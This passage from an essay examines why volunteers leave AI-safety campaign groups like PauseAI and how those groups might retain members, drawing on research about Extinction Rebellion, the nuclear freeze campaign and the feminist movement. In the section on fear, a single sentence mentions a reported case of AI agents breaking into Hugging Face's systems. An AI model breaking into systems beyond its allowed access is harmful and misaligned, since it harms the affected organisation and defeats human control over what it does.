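As of late November 2026, no AI campaign group was known to have published a survey of its former members. The evidence about why members leave therefore consists of scattered personal accounts and comparisons with other movements. Four features of the cause may make it harder to stay.

#### Deadlines

Eklöf and colleagues found that some former Extinction Rebellion members had joined planning an intense effort over a short period, while several current members had prepared to campaign for decades. "If you are going to fight your whole life, you need to take breaks," one current member said. Some AI campaigners expect superintelligence within two or three years, which gives them a good reason to work as hard as they can now. But a campaigner who gives up her job to work intensely for two years may have no money or energy left if the campaign is still needed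 in the third.

If a forecast gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and it hasn't arrived by 2029, that doesn't prove the forecast wrong. But a volunteer who remembers only the date may still feel misled. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues described a small American group that expected a great flood in December 1954. They reported that members who waited together became keener to spread their beliefs when the flood didn't come. However, Thomas Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) used archival records to argue that the group soon abandoned its beliefs and that the researchers had interfered with it. Organisers therefore can't rely on a missed deadline to bring people closer together.

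Forecasts of superintelligence can also move to an earlier date. This may bring back people who had drifted away, or lead others to think there is no longer time to do anything. A group could find out which effect is larger by comparing how many members become active with how many stop in the months after a well-known forecast moves earlier.

#### Fear of extinction

One of the current Extinction Rebellion members rejected the idea that it could ever be "too late", because even slow and inadequate action makes a difference. That is a reasonable view of climate change, since two degrees of warming is better than three. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, so someone who fears it can still try to reduce the risk from, say, 20% to 19%, but she will never be able to see that she has done so.

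Fear can also wear people down directly. Around the start of September 2026, one person in the effective altruism community wrote about feeling "pretty shaken" by an independent report on how AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Such reports bring new members to campaign groups, as the summer's sign-ups showed, but existing members read them too, often in more detail. A group that discusses every alarming development in its main chat could offer a separate channel for practical work, so that someone can design a poster without reading alarming news first.

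#### Isolation

The same person wrote about how lonely the AI situation could feel. Florence Passy and Marco Giugni's work on Swiss solidarity activists suggests why such loneliness might affect whether people stay. They argue that people stay when they connect activism with the rest of their lives, such as work, studies and family, and drift away when the two become separate.

On this theory, people on the professional route should find it easier to stay, because their colleagues share the concern and their work is part of the cause. A bartender or maths teacher may spend all day with people who never mention superintelligence. PauseAI could test this by asking new members how many people they regularly talk to about AI, and checking whether those who name more people stay longer. Activists could also connect the cause with their existing lives, such as a teacher running a lesson on how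 AI systems go wrong, which would take less time than joining another committee.

Meeting other members can relieve isolation for a while. The MIRI employee who attended PauseCon in Washington thought the protest had attracted little outside attention but had helped participants see themselves as people who speak up together. The employee also described a young man whose hands shook as he spoke to his representative's staff and who left the meeting full of pride. But if he lives 200 miles from the nearest other member, a monthly video call might do more to keep him involved than another trip to Washington.

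#### Few visible victories

Some people doubt, even before joining, that a campaign can succeed. A volunteer who runs welcome meetings for PauseAI wrote that, among people offered a flyer, those who thought social change was impossible resisted most strongly. Members may come to share this doubt if they see no progress. One organiser reported that PauseAI's protests in San Francisco had drawn a fairly constant 25 to 40 people for some time. In Sweden, lack of growth was one reason members of Extinction Rebellion lost faith.

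Eklöf and colleagues cite a study that followed activists over time and found they were more likely to stay if they weren't exhausted and if they thought their movement was close to achieving the change they wanted. Believing that superintelligence is close is different from believing that a treaty is close, and campaigners who talk mostly about how close superintelligence is may be giving people urgency without much hope.

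PauseAI UK can point to one possible success. In August 2025 it published an open letter, signed by more than 60 politicians, that criticised Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The company may have planned to do this anyway, so PauseAI UK can't be sure it deserves the credit. But volunteers who had contacted politicians could see that what they asked for had happened, while people working only for a global treaty have not yet seen that.

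### When the public loses interest

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze shows how quickly attention can disappear. In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The demand was simple and, like PauseAI's, required both sides to stop at once. In June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated in New York. That autumn, most of the states that held referendums on the proposal approved it, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour.

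The nuclear freeze campaign did not achieve a freeze. Ronald Reagan won re-election easily in 1984, and arms talks with the Soviet Union resumed the following year. Press coverage and donations declined, and in 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, an older peace group. That December the two governments signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles, which went further than a freeze for those weapons. Historians disagree about how much credit the campaign deserves.

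In 1985, a supporter of the nuclear freeze might have left because she thought the campaign had failed, since Reagan had been re-elected and the weapons were still being built, or because she thought it was no longer necessary, since the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating. AI groups could lose members for both reasons at once if companies or governments agreed to something that sounded reassuring but fell well short of a pause. They could prepare by telling members which agreements the group would consider sufficient.

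When a movement declines, some people leave because their group has closed. In *Organizational Mortality in a Declining Social Movement* (1995), Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo examined why some American peace organisations closed between 1988 and 1992, as the Cold War was ending, while others survived. Simiti cites their work as evidence that a movement can shrink through no fault of its members, because its issue no longer seems urgent. She adds that such changes usually affect the most committed activists less than others.

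If a local group's leader moves away and nobody replaces her, the remaining members will count as dropouts even though none of them decided to leave. A national organisation could keep many of them by calling within a few weeks and offering them a place in a remote team or a nearby group. It would need their contact details, which the departing leader may be the only person to have.

#### Keeping a movement alive between peaks

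The sociologist Verta Taylor studied how a movement can survive such a period. American women won the vote in 1920, and a new mass women's movement appeared in the 1960s. Taylor's *Social Movement Continuity* (1989) showed that a small core of feminists, particularly in the National Woman's Party, had kept campaigning in between for an equal rights amendment to the constitution, though many people assumed that little had happened. She called this abeyance, in which a movement holds on in a hostile political climate until conditions improve. In Corrigall-Brown's individual abeyance, by contrast, one person takes a break.

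The core passed on its contacts, its experience and its central demand. The National Organization for Women, founded in 1966, adopted the amendment as a goal the following year. The party had lasted partly because its members were intensely committed and knew each other well, and because its leaders could act without consulting many people.

Those qualities also made it hard to join. Its members were mostly white and well-off, they were getting older, and few younger women joined. A small AI group that survived a quiet decade in the same way might keep its arguments intact but become very bad at explaining them to newcomers.

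The AI safety community also kept an idea going through the long period of public indifference before ChatGPT. It produced arguments and experts that campaigners could use once the public became interested. This wasn't abeyance in Taylor's sense, because there had been no earlier mass movement to preserve.

PauseAI could prepare for a quiet period with fairly few resources. It would need a contact list that several people can use, written instructions for running its campaigns, and perhaps a dozen local groups that keep meeting even if only four people come. Members who had taken a break would then have something to return to. PauseAI would also have to stop judging those groups by their growth, because their leaders might give up if they were expected to achieve growth that nobody could have achieved at the time.

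### Evidence for the usual remedies

Campaign guides often recommend friendship, rest, rotating roles and attainable goals. The evidence for these recommendations varies, but none comes from an experiment that measured whether volunteers stayed for months.

| Practice | Main evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship | People with closer ties to other members usually stay longer, though not in every study | Correlational |
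| Rest | Activists say that breaks help them, and people who are less exhausted stay longer | Anecdotal for breaks, correlational for exhaustion |
| Rotating roles | Freeman and other experienced activists recommend it | Anecdotal |
| Attainable goals | People who think success is near stay longer | Correlational |

**Friendship** comes closest to having causal evidence. In Han's telephone experiment, calls that were more personal brought more people back, but this shows the effect of a single call on attendance at one more event, not the effect of friendship on whether people stay for a year.

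Much of the advice about **rest** comes from people who never left. Wehr and Downton (1998), in *Persistent Pacifism*, based their theory of lasting commitment on interviews with thirty persistent peace activists. Driscoll (2020) reports that environmental activists avoid burnout by spending time in nature, concentrating on what they can control, and building their careers around the environment. People who burned out may have spent just as much time in nature. In discussing an earlier book by Downton and Wehr, *How do we keep going* objects that conditions for peace activists in a small American town in the 1980s aren't universal.

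Extinction Rebellion starts meetings with a check-in, in which each person says how they are and how much work they have. Current members told Eklöf and colleagues that this made it easier to turn down a task without feeling ashamed. A check-in would take a group of eight about ten minutes, which is short enough that groups could try it without better evidence.

Freeman recommended **rotating roles** to spread power, not to keep members. Rotation should also make it easier to take a break, because somebody else already knows how to do the job. But it can take a task away from someone who enjoys it and give it to someone who doesn't. A group could instead ask every role-holder once a year if she wants to continue, and have her train a deputy either way.

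**Attainable goals** probably help keep members, but people who expect success may stay because they are more optimistic or belong to better-run groups. A group can also drift if it keeps choosing goals it can achieve instead of goals that would reduce the risk. PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind avoided that problem fairly well, since early access for safety testers is both achievable and relevant to superintelligence.

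Rest would be the easiest of the four to test. PauseAI could randomly assign half its regular volunteers to take a scheduled month off, with a named deputy and a return date, and let the others carry on as usual. If half the volunteers would normally still be active after a year, the test would need about 170 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 65%. The month off might instead lead some volunteers to quit because they found they preferred having their evenings free.
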